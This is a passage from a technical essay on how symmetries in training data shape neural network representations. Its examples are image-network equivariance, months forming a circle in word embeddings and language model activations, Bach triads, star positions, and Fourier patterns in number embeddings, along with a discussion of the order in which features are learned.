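Wu and colleagues compare this to the equivariance that their own networks learned, whose ρ-set circuits also store whole orbits. Smaller orbits need fewer neurons in those circuits, but Olah and colleagues didn't test whether orbit size affects which features an image network learns.

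Later layers can turn a family of copies into an invariant feature. In InceptionV1, curve detectors at different angles feed into a circle detector, which responds the same way however the image is rotated. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed into a detector that responds to both. The network also builds families of rotated features from nearly invariant ones, so features with one-point orbits don't consistently appear in earlier layers than features with large orbits.

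The evidence comes mostly from selected examples in one network, InceptionV1, although Olah and colleagues report some equivariance in every model of natural images they had studied. Some families of features have gaps, and others, such as detectors for dogs with short and long snouts, don't correspond to a group. InceptionV1 is convolutional, so its architecture already supplies the shifted copies of each feature. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, note that vision Transformers succeed without this built-in symmetry, which suggests that training data and augmentation matter too.

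### Months on a circle

Language models arrange the twelve months roughly in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a symmetry of the text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year.

They start with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and that a simple model learns from which words appear close together. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. Define

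M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

M_ij is zero if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as that. Earlier work showed that training makes the dot product of the two words' embeddings approximately equal to M_ij, as far as the number of dimensions allows.

Suppose that for months M_ij = C(i − j), where C depends only on the distance round the calendar. Then for each frequency k,

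Σⱼ C(i − j) · cos(2πkj/12) = λ_k · cos(2πki/12),

and the same holds for the sine. Multiplying M by a wave therefore returns the same wave, scaled by its strength λ_k. The waves are the natural coordinates of M, and up to a common factor the embedding of month i contains the pair

√λ_k · cos(2πki/12), √λ_k · sin(2πki/12)

for each frequency with positive strength. If k = 1 is the strongest, the two largest coordinates put the months on a circle. Adding a coordinate from k = 2 bends the circle into the shape of a saddle.

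Karkada and colleagues tested this on embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights. Both gave the predicted circle. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane repeated the test on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. A function of distance alone explained 87% of the variation in M between pairs of months. In the main plane, neighbouring months were typically 31° apart, close to the ideal 30°.

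Years work similarly, except that a timeline has ends. Shifting every year forwards pushes the last one off the end, so the shifts don't form a group acting on a finite list of years. Karkada and colleagues solve this case separately and predict an open, rippled curve, which they also find in the embeddings and in Gemma.

### Breaking the symmetry

The symmetry in real text is only approximate, and the exceptions distort the models' representations. Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles about the two world wars, and the curve that represents years has kinks at those dates. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month.

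Karkada and colleagues also deliberately broke the symmetry by setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. The embeddings still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May").

The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which shows the reverse pattern. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the mathematical model, every seasonal word has its own place in the year and adds to the strength of the same few waves. So when there are many seasonal words, changing the 144 entries for pairs of months makes little difference.

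The circle therefore reflects a cycle that runs through much of the vocabulary, not a symmetry among the month names alone. This makes the explanation more robust, but it also means that one can't test it just by deleting the sentences in which two months appear together.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues prove a general version of the result. Suppose that, for any two words in a family, exactly one element of a finite group carries the first to the second, and that M is unchanged when the group acts on both words. Then the embedding coordinates are matrix entries of the group's irreps. The strength of each pattern in the text determines which entries are largest. For the months, these entries are the Fourier waves.

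The 24 major and minor triads in music provide a test in which the order of transformations matters. Transposition moves all the notes of a triad up or down together, and inversion turns the intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor. These moves form a group of 24 elements. Every triad has a trivial stabiliser, and all the triads lie in one orbit.

In 371 chorales by Bach, a table with this symmetry explained 82% of the variation in M. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The predicted positions in the leading plane had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match. This plane corresponds to frequency 5 and shows the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. At this frequency, each semitone rotates a chord's position by 150°. A fifth is seven semitones, so it rotates the position by 1,050°,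 which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours on the circle.

The third test uses stars, with the rotations of a sphere as the group. In Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion weights, the activations for 188 stars and constellations follow spherical harmonics, the equivalent of Fourier waves on a sphere. The slowest-varying harmonics come first, and five of the seven models tested show the same order.

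The link to word statistics is weaker here. Storan and colleagues found a similar but fainter pattern in four astronomy books, which they had selected from 24 because words for nearby stars tended to appear together in them. That selection makes some agreement likely. In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long, words for nearby stars did not tend to appear together. The language models' training data may have included far more stargazing guides, but this is a guess.

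The authors acknowledge that most families of words probably have no such symmetry. Their theorems also concern word embeddings, and the evidence that the activations of larger models sometimes look the same is empirical.

### Numbers

A Fourier pattern need not reflect anything a network can use, as research on numbers shows. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings are wave-like and highly consistent across models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find the same main periods, 2, 5 and 10, in every language model they examined, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. Such a list has a period of ten because round numbers are common.

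To see where the pattern comes from, Fu and colleagues trained language models with 300 million weights on altered text. In one version, they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies. The model trained on this version still showed the Fourier pattern, but a linear classifier could no longer read a number's remainder from its embedding. With the original text, the classifier did this well for some divisors. The table gives the classifier's score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, along with the orbit size of the pattern of remainders when the numbers from 0 to 999 shift cyclically by one.

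| Divisor | Orbit size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 96 |
| 4 | 4 | 35 |
| 5 | 5 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 85 |

The score for 4 is the lowest, but it should be higher than those for 5 and 10 if small orbits were easier to learn. The decimal system explains the results better, because a number's last digit is enough to give the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, while the remainder for 4 depends on the last two digits.

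Fu and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on addition in other bases. In base 15, the classifier could perfectly read only the remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, it did no better than chance, even though the alternation between odd and even numbers still has an orbit of only two elements.

### Which features come first?

Paul and Venkatasubramanian cite the order of layers as evidence that simple features come first, but this order doesn't show when each feature appeared during training.

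Ingrosso and Goldt compared a network trained on the sharp-edged images with one trained on the Gaussian control. Early in training, both had the same error on the sharp-edged images, so both had learned only from correlations between pairs of pixels. Their errors diverged later, about when the first network's filters became local. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models also learn correlations between pairs of words before more complicated statistics.

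Explanations that don't involve groups can also account for such an order. It could come from the strength of each pattern in the data, which determines the order of learning in the linear network that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved. It could also come from frequency bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones.

For the months, these explanations conflict with an orbit rule. Suppose, for illustration, that C halves with each month of separation and that contributions from both directions round the calendar are added together. The table gives each wave's strength and its orbit size under one-month shifts. The last column assumes that each wave starts at a strength of one millionth and grows according to the equation for the linear network, which also describes gradient descent on the embeddings in this model.

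| Cycles per year | Orbit size | Place by orbit size | Strength | Time to learn half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | joint last | 1.95 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4th | 1.00 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3rd | 0.60 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2nd | 0.43 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 12 | joint last | 0.35 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1st | 0.33 | 19.1 |

Under an orbit rule, models would learn the pattern that alternates from month to month first and the yearly wave last. Strength and frequency bias both predict the opposite order. In the embeddings from Wikipedia, the yearly wave is the strongest, followed by the twice-yearly wave. These measurements describe finished embeddings, so they don't directly show which wave appeared first. They do show that a model with few dimensions would keep the yearly wave rather than the alternating pattern, which has the smallest orbit.

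The chords show that the strongest wave need not be the slowest. In Bach's chorales, the strongest wave turns five times as fast as the slowest, so chords a fifth apart are neighbours in the leading plane. If the slowest wave were the strongest, chords a semitone apart would be neighbours instead.
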